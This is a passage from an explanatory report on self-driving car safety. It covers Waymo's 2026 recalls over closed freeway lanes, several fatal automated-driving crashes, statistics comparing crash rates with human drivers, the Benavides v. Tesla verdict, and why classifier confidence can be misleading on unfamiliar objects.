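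| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back the traffic |
| 9 November | Not published | Three incidents in closed lanes |

The clustering fits a fleet with shared software. All 13 spring incidents happened on three days.

In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a robotaxi from San Mateo to San Francisco when it drove through a construction zone with police chasing it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade said that the lanes were merging, that he could see construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the highway and entered a residential neighbourhood. In a car with driver assistance, Slade would have been expected to take the wheel.

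Waymo said that in the May entries its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception error, which better training examples of cones and signs might reduce. The second is a planning error. Planning software commonly scores each possible path, with penalties for coming close to a lorry, braking hard or crossing a line of cones. If the penalty for crossing the cones is too small, the car may correctly identify the closure and still enter it to get away from merging traffic. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these factors, so this example only illustrates the kind of mistake the filing describes.

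Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips after the May incidents and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed any car that detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned roadworks in advance and give cars more remote help if they entered a construction zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

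### Why the June remedy did not prevent more entries

Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department noted that the November incidents came after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

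On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. This time the recall included the sixth generation of its system as well as the fifth. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, a car may enter a closed freeway lane in unusual circumstances and continue driving in it. The company was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

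Waymo has not explained publicly why the June software was insufficient. One weakness in its design was that the instruction to slow down applied only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it could not help a car that had missed the signs and cones altogether. Better recognition was supposed to reduce such misses, but engineers can most easily test an improvement on the scenes that prompted it, and the next crew may set out its cones differently. Advance information about roadworks helps with closures announced correctly, but much less with those that start early or that police create on the spot.

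The defect may also have been broader than Waymo thought in June, when it described cars entering construction zones. In November it described closed lanes in general. There were no roadworks on Interstate 280, where police were running a traffic break, in which patrol vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. A person understands that overtaking the patrol cars is forbidden even when the lane beside them is empty, but software that treats them as slow vehicles will look for a way to pass them.

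A later software release could have reintroduced the fault, as happened with the school buses. The count in the November recall begins on 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. It is also possible that the June software reduced the number of entries. To find out, one would have to compare the number of incidents per roadwork passed before and after the update, and Waymo has published neither rate.

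California will lift its order once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations. Unlike a software repair, restricting the operational design domain takes effect immediately and works even if nobody understands the fault. The spring restriction also worked while it lasted, but the judgement that the cars were ready to return was wrong.

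### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, concerning junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the fullest account of the crash that led to it, on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer.

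The car had therefore recognised both the officer and the gesture, but it wrongly treated the order as finished once it could no longer see the officer. In Tempe and San Francisco, the software had also lost information it still needed about a pedestrian. Training on separate images would not teach a car to keep following an order, because each image shows only whether an officer is signalling at that moment. The car needs either a rule that keeps the order in force until the officer cancels it, or training on sequences long enough to include the period when the officer is out of view.

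Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars

Waymo cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes, and the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

In January 2025, a collision in San Francisco involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed a person and a domestic animal. It was the first fatal crash to involve an autonomous car without a safety driver. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. On the night of 7 August 2026, a car hit a man on Maple Avenue in Dallas, and he died. Police say the impact caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car,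 causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

The Dallas crash began much as the Cruise crash did, with another driver hitting a pedestrian. The Cruise car could probably have avoided the woman by braking sooner, so a car that is not at fault may still have been able to do something. No published timeline of the Dallas crash shows when the Waymo's sensors detected the man or whether the car had room to respond.

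Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child at around 6 mph near a primary school in Santa Monica, California.

### Comparing injury rates

Waymo claims its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The number of crashes has risen as the fleet has grown. In Los Angeles County, Waymo reported 69 crashes in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. Of the 186 crashes it had reported there so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still. Just over 80 percent of the 186 caused no apparent injury, and many were so minor that human drivers would probably not have reported them.

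Counting only serious crashes avoids much of that problem, since they rarely go unreported. Waymo says that its cars drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury, and that human drivers would have had 11 such crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as those drivers, the probability of no such crashes would be *e*⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 60,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The highest crash rate consistent with zero crashes, at 95 percent confidence, is still about 73 percent below the human rate.

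However, the result depends on the expected number, 11, which Waymo calculated. A fair benchmark has to reflect the same streets, times of day and weather, and small choices about these can change the expected number considerably. The zero also needs checking against the county's crash data, in which fewer than 1 percent of the 186 crashes in 2026, so one at most, caused a suspected serious injury. If there was one, it may have happened after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

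Kris Kusano, who oversees safety data research at Waymo, calls the evidence that its cars are safer than average drivers "quite conclusive". Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped build a public dashboard of self-driving car crashes, thinks autonomous vehicles are likely to be "quite safer" in most driving conditions, but only where companies now allow them to operate. Sceptics say companies have an incentive to under-report or misclassify incidents. A comparison led by outsiders, using Waymo's full mileage data, would resolve some of these doubts.

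Injury rates also leave out most of the failures in this section. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed-lane incidents, so they don't affect its serious-crash figures. Its cars can be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still be worse at recognising that people are working in a lane.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are far rarer than serious injuries, so they take longer to compare. Let *r* be the human death rate per mile and *n* the number of miles a fleet has driven. If the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and deaths occur independently, the probability of no deaths at all is *e*^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with no deaths attributed to it therefore needs

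miles = 3 / *r*

before one can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. American drivers have recently had around 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 250 million miles. The human rate has been falling, and a lower rate raises the requirement. So does every death that counts against the fleet.

| Deaths counted against the fleet | Miles needed at 1.2 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.0 deaths per 100 million |
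|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 300 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 474 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 775 million |

Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its cars had driven the equivalent of Route 66 more than 110,000 times. The historic road was about 2,450 miles long, so this comes to roughly 270 million miles. That is just over the 250 million miles Waymo needs if none of the three deaths counts against it, but less than half the distance it needs if all three do.

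Counting all three deaths overstates Waymo's rate relative to the national one, which spreads a death in a two-car crash over the miles of both cars. Counting none understates it, because the national rate includes deaths for which no driver was to blame, such as some in which a pedestrian stepped into the road. The national rate also covers rural roads, bad weather and old cars, so the human rate on the city streets where Waymo does most of its driving may well be below 1.2. At 0.8, the required distance with no deaths would be 375 million miles.

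The formula also assumes that the fleet's risk stays constant while the miles accumulate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. One release in August 2025 made its cars drive past stopped school buses. Failures are also not independent, because thousands of cars share the same software. Seven of them entered active roadworks on one day in May 2026. If workers had been standing in those lanes, several people could have died before Waymo took its cars off the freeway.

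## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight fatal crashes with the San Francisco crash and Waymo's two recurring faults. A response counts as suitable if the designers had permitted it and it could have prevented or greatly reduced the harm. "Unknown" means the public record does not settle the question.

| Case | Hazard detected? | Type on the list? | Unusual condition? | Suitable response available? | Response withheld to avoid false alarms? | Human supervisor failed? |
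|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact | Yes | Night, no crosswalk | Yes, until about 2 seconds before impact | Yes, for one second | Yes (paid safety driver) |
| Williston, 2016 | No record of it | Trucks from behind, not from the side | No | Not for crossing traffic | Possibly, by a radar filter | Yes |
| Mountain View, 2018 | No | No | Faded lane line, low sun | No | Unknown | Yes |
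| Delray Beach, 2019 | Inconsistently | Trucks from behind, not from the side | Dark, just before dawn | Not for crossing traffic | Probably (two sensors had to agree) | Yes |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Unknown | Yes | Stopped car in a live lane at night | Emergency braking only | Yes, by the cruise control | Yes |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Yes, 0.4 seconds before impact | Yes | Stopped car in a live lane at night | Emergency braking only | Yes | Yes |
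| Rimrock, 2023 | Unknown | Yes | Blinding sun glare | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear (same glare) |
| Tongling, 2025 | Yes, 2 to 4 seconds before impact | Not for emergency braking | Roadworks at night | Gentle slowing only | Probably | Unclear (took over in about a second) |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Yes, then lost | Yes | Person thrown from the next lane | Yes, staying still | No | Nobody aboard |
| Waymo, school buses | Usually | Yes | No | Yes, staying still | No | Nobody aboard |
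| Waymo, closed lanes | Sometimes | Yes | Roadworks, police traffic break | Yes | No | Nobody aboard |

The software detected the hazard in some form in four of the eight fatal crashes, but Tempe is the only one where it certainly did so early enough for a controlled stop. In Philadelphia, full braking at the first detection would have made little difference. A detector that finds stopped cars only half a second before impact needs much the same fix as one that never finds them.

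Few of the conditions were unusual. Trucks cross highways, cars break down at night, and the sun is low every morning and evening. Pedestrians were also common where Elaine Herzberg died. The NTSB reported that the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there over 24 hours in June 2018, along about 500 feet of road with no sidewalk. A nearby concert probably raised the number. The combination of conditions was usually rare, such as a stopped car, darkness, high speed and another vehicle that may have blocked the view.

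Uber and Ford limited braking to avoid false alarms, and Tesla and Xiaomi probably did so for the same reason, although the four companies used different sensors and wrote their software separately. Each could accept more missed hazards because a person had the job of watching the road. The driverless cars made a different mistake. The Cruise car and the Waymos beside school buses stopped, but then set off again because of rules about keeping the road clear.

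When a supervisor catches the software's mistake, there is usually no crash to investigate, so the last column doesn't prove that human supervision always fails. Walter Huang had corrected his Tesla's steering at least twice before the day he died, and those corrections became known only because of the crash. The table can't show how often drivers fail or how often each type of software fault occurs.

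### Too few examples of rare situations

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 10,000 such kinds and that a car encounters each one once in 10 million miles on average. The car would then encounter one of them about every 1,000 miles. A developer that had recorded 10 million miles would still have no example of about 37 percent of the kinds (*e*⁻¹), or roughly 3,700. Its cars would encounter one of those missing kinds about every 2,700 miles.

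The argument for blaming the data is strongest when it also covers the braking rules. Designers restricted braking because their detectors produced too many false alarms, and one of the main ways to reduce false alarms is to use better training examples. On this view, the one-second delay in Tempe and Ford's 65 mph rule resulted from detectors that had learned too little.

This explanation best fits the cameras at Delray Beach and Philadelphia. Tesla's software detected the side of a truck only some of the time, and Ford's software reported no threat from a car that investigators could make out in a tiny image. More training examples of those scenes might well have helped.

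Incomplete training data is the weakest explanation for Waymo's errors around school buses. The cars recognised the buses and had behaved properly around them until an update changed another part of the software. It is also a weak explanation for Uber's lack of a rule for jaywalkers. Safety drivers could mark unusual events on a tablet, and Uber regularly reviewed video from the car's 11 cameras, according to the NTSB. Uber therefore had a way to collect examples of people crossing outside crosswalks, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the missing rule.

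Ford might have dropped its 65 mph rule if it had had better data. But the data was at most an indirect cause, because the rule applied no matter how well the sensors identified a stopped car.

### Rules that handled uncertainty badly

No developer can record every situation, so designers must decide in advance what a car will do when its software is uncertain. In several crashes, the software had signs of trouble it could have acted on: in Tempe its label for the object kept changing, at Delray Beach the camera and radar data conflicted, and in San Francisco a pedestrian disappeared in front of the bumper. A car can slow down or stay still in response to such signs even if its software has not precisely identified the object.

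Bad rules are the most convincing explanation for Tempe, San Francisco and the school buses. They also explain much of Tongling, where the software reported an obstacle but was not permitted to brake hard for it. After the NTSB's findings on the two Ford crashes, Ford said in its defence that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to the Texas television station KVIA. If nothing was broken, the limits that mattered were in the design.

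The explanation is weakest where the software had no sign of trouble. The records from Williston contain no trace of the truck, and the system at Mountain View was not built to detect the barrier. Every automated car needs some version of the rule "assume the road is clear if nothing is detected" to move, even if one could call it a bad rule.

More cautious rules also cause needless braking. Uber reported no such problem after it dropped its one-second delay, but its low-speed tests are weak evidence of what would happen on a motorway.

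### Reliance on people to supervise

Uber knew its software was unfinished, and the makers of Level 2 systems tell customers to watch the road. Both designs depended on a person to catch mistakes. The argument against this arrangement is that automation complacency was predictable, so a company that relies on constant attention should expect that safeguard to fail.

A simple formula shows why better software may not solve the problem:

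crashes per mile = hazards the software misses per mile × share of those that the driver also misses

If the software misses a hazard every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99 percent of those misses, there is a crash every 100,000 miles. Say an update reduces the misses to one every 10,000 miles. If the driver comes to trust the software and catches only 90 percent, there is still a crash every 100,000 miles. These numbers are invented too, and nobody has measured the trade-off this precisely, but they fit the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's finding that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars without them.

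Poor supervision best explains Tempe, Williston and San Antonio, where the hazard was in plain view for seconds and the person was looking elsewhere or had largely stopped taking part in the driving. Philadelphia is less clear, because the driver was drunk and might have crashed even without automation.

Driver inattention cannot explain the crashes of driverless cars, and it explains little about Tongling, where the driver took over about a second after the warning. At Rimrock, human drivers had already failed to cope with the glare before the Tesla arrived. Inattention also doesn't explain why the software needed human intervention in any of the cases.

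### What it would take to blame the training data

The NTSB has adopted probable causes for six of these crashes: Tempe, the three early Tesla crashes and the two Ford ones. It did not mention training data in any of the six. The closest it came was citing "system limitations" at Mountain View and BlueCruise's inability to detect and respond to the stopped Honda in San Antonio, either of which could have many causes. The NTSB did criticise Uber's software in its separate findings on Tempe, concluding that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous.

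The training data may still have been inadequate. Uber gave investigators what the NTSB calls a comprehensive dataset, but it covered the car's last trip and its preparation, not the examples used to train the classifier. This gap distorts any comparison of the three explanations. Bad rules look like the best explanation partly because investigators can learn about a braking rule from an engineer or a log file, but can't see a shortage of examples in a private training set.

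With access to the training set, investigators could count the examples that resemble the crash and check whether the model makes more errors on scenes with fewer training examples. This could reveal a weakness in the model, but it would not prove that the weakness caused a particular death.

A replay of the crash would come closer. Engineers would retrain the model with more examples of the relevant kind, run it on the recorded sensor data, and vary the model and the rules separately:

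- The old model with the old rules should reproduce the crash. If it doesn't, the replay is unreliable.
- If the retrained model avoids the crash under the old rules, more data would have been enough.
- If the old model avoids it under new rules, better rules would have been enough.
- If only the retrained model with new rules avoids it, neither change would have worked alone.

The new training examples must not include the crash itself, because the model could memorise it. Engineers would also have to run the retrained model on ordinary drives, since a car that brakes for everything would pass a test that replays the crash. Once the car brakes earlier than it did in the crash, the recording no longer matches what its sensors would have received, so engineers would have to simulate the rest.

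Uber has come closest to this by rerunning the Tempe crash on newer software. But by then Uber had changed several rules and how the software combined its sensors' readings, so its result corresponds only to the last of the four runs. Such a replay is probably impossible for the Ford crashes, because the Philadelphia car's module kept only two seconds of processed output and the San Antonio car's kept nothing.

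### When "engaged" does not mean driving

The NTSB does not investigate most crashes, and the public record consists largely of what companies report to NHTSA. In that data, a system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A car at 70 mph travels about 940 metres in that time.

On 22 August 2026, a Tesla Model Y on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and collided head-on with a Chevrolet, killing its driver, 68-year-old Phillip Eastman. Tesla reported the status of its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash*, which relies on reporting by Electrek, explains that this means Tesla had confirmed from the car's data that Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The status would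 be the same whether the software steered off the road or the Tesla's driver took over first and lost control.

The details that could distinguish between these possibilities are missing. Tesla kept confidential the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. It gave the speed before the crash as 37 mph, but UA.News notes that this may not be the speed at which the car left the road.

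A shorter window could miss relevant crashes. In the crashes with emergency vehicles that NHTSA examined, Autopilot disengaged on average less than a second before impact, so many of them would not be counted if "engaged" meant active at the moment of impact. The 30-second rule is useful for finding crashes to investigate, but it is a poor basis for deciding what caused them.

Drivers' accounts can mislead too. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told the authorities that he had been using driver assistance when the car left the road, according to Claims Journal's *Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency* (2026). But according to data from the car in NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator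 all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The street had a 30 mph speed limit and ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right.

Fortune (2026) reports that this evidence suggests the software was not to blame. That is a reasonable reading, but the NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Covering Katy, a local news outlet, reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July and that the NTSB's findings match what Tesla said publicly four days after the crash.

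### How a jury divided the blame

Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages, so a jury must rely on other evidence, as a federal jury in Miami did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

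Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students. Failure to recognise the hazard therefore can't fully explain the crash. Tesla has said McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. If so, the case raises the same difficulty as Katy, because the software was on but the driver had overridden part of what it would have done.

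In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and McGee mainly responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. These figures come from Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The 33 percent is a legal judgement about responsibility, not an estimate of how much better software would have reduced the chance of the crash. It also doesn't show how much responsibility lay with the detector, the braking rules or the way Tesla described Autopilot to its customers.

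The lawsuit also showed how much a crash record can depend on the manufacturer. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

The same judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash (Curley, 9 November 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal still appeared to be undecided in November.

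Part of the appeal concerns only the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a statement by a group that supports Tesla's side, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify them. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That share is about $43 million, so the limit would cut the award from $200 million to about $129 million. The total compensation is also about $129 million, and if the limit were based on that total, the $200 million award would fall within it, at about one and a half times the compensation.

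## Why a fixed list of classes gives confident wrong answers

Self-driving software can misjudge what is in front of a car partly because the arithmetic that classifiers commonly use to choose a label can produce a confident answer even when no label on the list is right. A jury can divide the blame for a crash without establishing why the software made its mistake.

### Percentages that must add up to 100

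A classifier calculates a score for each type on its list. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into percentages. With three types, the formula for a vehicle is

share for vehicle = *e*^(vehicle score) / (*e*^(vehicle score) + *e*^(pedestrian score) + *e*^(bicycle score))

where *e* is about 2.718. The table works through one set of scores, then doubles them.

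| Type | Score | Share (percent) | Doubled score | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 | 93.6 | 8 | 99.7 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.03 |

Softmax divides 100 percent among vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle even if the object is a mattress, leaving no share for the possibility that all three labels are wrong. It also uses only the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same 93.6 percent for "vehicle" as 4, 1 and 0. An object that fits all three types badly can therefore get the same result as one that fits "vehicle" well.

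Training tends to push the correct label's share towards 100. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that share. If the object is a vehicle, doubling the scores in the table cuts the penalty from 0.066 to 0.003, so the training program keeps increasing the scores even after the network picks the right label. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the usual explanation for overconfidence is that networks are large enough to memorise their training data. But the review cites work showing that some much simpler classifiers are overconfident even with plenty of data.

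Some detectors avoid the fixed total by scoring each type separately, and others add a "background" type for image areas that contain no object. An unfamiliar object can then score low on every type or be classified as background. The software may discard it, so the detector fails to report the object instead of giving it a confident wrong label.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for a common kind of network, the percentages can concentrate on one class instead of evening out as an object becomes less like anything in the training data.

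ReLU is an operation used in many networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, within which the scores change in straight lines. The outermost regions extend forever. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by larger and larger numbers eventually moves the input into one of these regions, where it stays. One type's score then grows faster than the others, without limit.

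Suppose that in such a region the vehicle score rises by 0.4 with each step outwards, the pedestrian score rises by 0.1 and the bicycle score doesn't change. After 10 steps the scores are 4, 1 and 0, and after 20 they are 8, 2 and 0, as in the table. After 30 steps the share for "vehicle" is 99.99 percent, although the input has only moved further from the training data.

The proof has three main conditions:

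- The network's scores must change in straight lines within each region, as they do with ReLU.
- No two types may have scores that change in exactly the same way within a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.
- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Camera images don't meet the last condition, because pixels have a maximum value. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, but their experiments show that the problem remains. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten types of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 94.9 percent on new photographs of those types and 80.0 percent on photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct label. They also multiplied the pixel values of random noise until the network reached 99.9 percent confidence, then cut the values back to the valid range. The network was still more than 95 percent confident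 about 99.9 percent of these images.

The images of house numbers are closer to the problem on the road than random noise or multiplied pixel values. A car won't encounter random noise on a motorway, and multiplying pixel values is a poor model of encountering a new kind of object. Confidence fell on the house numbers, so it contained some useful information, but it remained high even though every answer was wrong.

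Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give low confidence on noise. Its average confidence fell to 26 percent on house numbers but stayed at 76 percent on photographs from CIFAR-100, which covers 100 other types of object. Unfamiliar objects that look like the training data, such as a new kind of vehicle, are thus harder to flag than noise.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) later addressed the growth in confidence itself by replacing the network's fixed weights with a range of plausible ones. Far from the training data, the scores still grow, but so does their spread across the plausible weights. The two effects roughly cancel out, so confidence levels off below 100 percent. Changing only the network's last layer is enough, though the proof covers only choosing between two classes.

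The level of confidence can still be too high. The variance of the scores grows with the square of the distance from the training data, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the scores do. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig added a term that makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the scores, and confidence falls towards an even split between the classes.

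Other evidence suggests that ordinary networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs even without such changes. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that their outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. For a classifier, this constant is close to the proportions of the labels in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the parts of the network that don't depend on the input largely determined the output.

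This does not contradict the proof, because the proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, and Kang and colleagues mostly tested ordinary images and text. They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. Their tests used familiar labels in changed conditions, so the results don't show what happens with a new kind of object.

Falling back on a constant prediction may not be very cautious on a road, either. In the Tokyo driving data published in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 82 percent of the road users and objects were cars, 4 percent pedestrians and less than 1 percent bicycles. A classifier that fell back on this mix would still give "car" a probability of 82 percent.

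The proof also applies to ReLU networks rather than to every modern network, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate its scope. Many newer image models use smoother functions. The 2025 review of calibration reports that recent models, especially those that do not use convolutions (small filters applied across the whole image), are among the best at matching confidence to accuracy. Softmax outputs, however, add up to a fixed total in any network.

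### New objects and familiar objects in new conditions

The list has no correct label for the cyclist towing a canoe, but it does have one for a cyclist in fog. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines this difference by what the training data contains. In a "semantic" corner case, the scene looks familiar but contains an object whose label is absent or nearly absent from the data. In a "covariate" corner case, the labels are familiar but the whole image is unusual, for example because of the weather or the light. An unknown object on a foggy road is an example of both.

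A third kind of danger involves neither. A child may run out from behind a parked car in good light, and the classifier may label the child correctly as soon as the camera has a clear view. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the image lacks the needed information in such cases, so the car has to slow down near parked cars.

Softmax can divide the percentages more evenly when a familiar object is hard to identify, such as in fog. An even split is also the most cautious result it can give for a new kind of object, so the two cases can look the same. If a classifier gives "pedestrian" and "bicycle" about half each, the object could be a person walking a bicycle or something that isn't on the list. The car should probably slow down in either case.

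Open-set recognition is classification with the option "none of the known types". *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reviews it together with out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input resembles the training data. The two can give different results. For example, a pedestrian in fog may be out of distribution, but "none of the known types" would be wrong because pedestrians are a known type.

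The simplest open-set method rejects every label whose share is below a minimum. With a minimum of 90 percent, it would accept the label in the table's first example even if the object were a mattress. Hein and colleagues point out that rejection cannot catch the confident errors their proof describes. Another method adds an "unknown" type and trains it on miscellaneous objects, but the developer has to choose these objects, and a new object may resemble a vehicle more than it resembles any of them.

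Software can also assign the label "unknown" with as much confidence as any other. In driving data released by the ride-hailing company Lyft, Ivanovic and colleagues found that the software had labelled 72 percent of objects "unknown", with almost no uncertainty on average.

### Why calibration on familiar data is not enough

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns 90 percent confidence to 1,000 labels, about 900 of them should be correct. Engineers often measure calibration by grouping predictions of similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

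A developer who tested the CIFAR-10 network only on its own ten types of object would have found it fairly well calibrated. On new photographs of those types, it was right 91.1 percent of the time with an average confidence of 94.9 percent, a gap of about 4 percentage points. That test would have missed its errors on unfamiliar objects such as house numbers, where it was never right and the gap was 80 points.

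A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a number that engineers choose using test images. Dividing 8, 2 and 0 by 2 lowers the share for "vehicle" from 99.7 to 93.6 percent. The correction takes little compute and doesn't change which label comes first. But the test images are usually familiar ones, and scores that grow without limit will eventually produce near-certainty whatever fixed divisor is used.

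Rare objects also have little effect on average accuracy. If a test contains a million objects and the classifier gets all 1,000 objects of an unusual type wrong, correcting those errors would raise its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Its accuracy could therefore look excellent even if it never classified that type correctly.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including wildlife photographs and medical scans, and measured how calibration changed when the place, equipment or population did. For single models, using a few unrelated images, even photographs of textures, when adjusting the confidence improved calibration under these changes. Starting from a large model already trained on other images also helped. However, methods that improved calibration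 in changed conditions often made it worse in familiar ones. None of the tasks involved driving, and the correct label was always among the options, so the results are limited evidence about new kinds of objects.

### How much remains unseen

Adding examples to the training data can turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar one. How much is still missing can be estimated from the situations that a fleet has recorded only once. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000,000 encounters into types of situation and finds that 500 types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is

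types seen exactly once / number of encounters = 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.05 percent

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. One way to see why it works is to remove each encounter from the record in turn and check whether its type still appears among the rest. For 500 of the million encounters it would not, so each of those would have been new to a developer who had recorded all the others.

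At 0.05 percent, a car would meet a new type about once in 2,000 encounters. More data lowers the rate, but with diminishing returns. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give the expected chance of a new type after *N* encounters as the sum, over all types, of

*p* × (1 − *p*)^*N*

where *p* is the probability of one type. For an invented example, take four groups of rare situations. Each situation occurs once in 100,000 encounters in the first group, once in a million in the second, once in 10 million in the third and once in 100 million in the fourth. Each group as a whole makes up 0.02 percent of encounters.

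| Encounters recorded | Chance that the next is of a new type |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.045 percent (1 in 2,200) |
| 10 million | 0.025 percent (1 in 3,900) |
| 100 million | 0.007 percent (1 in 13,600) |

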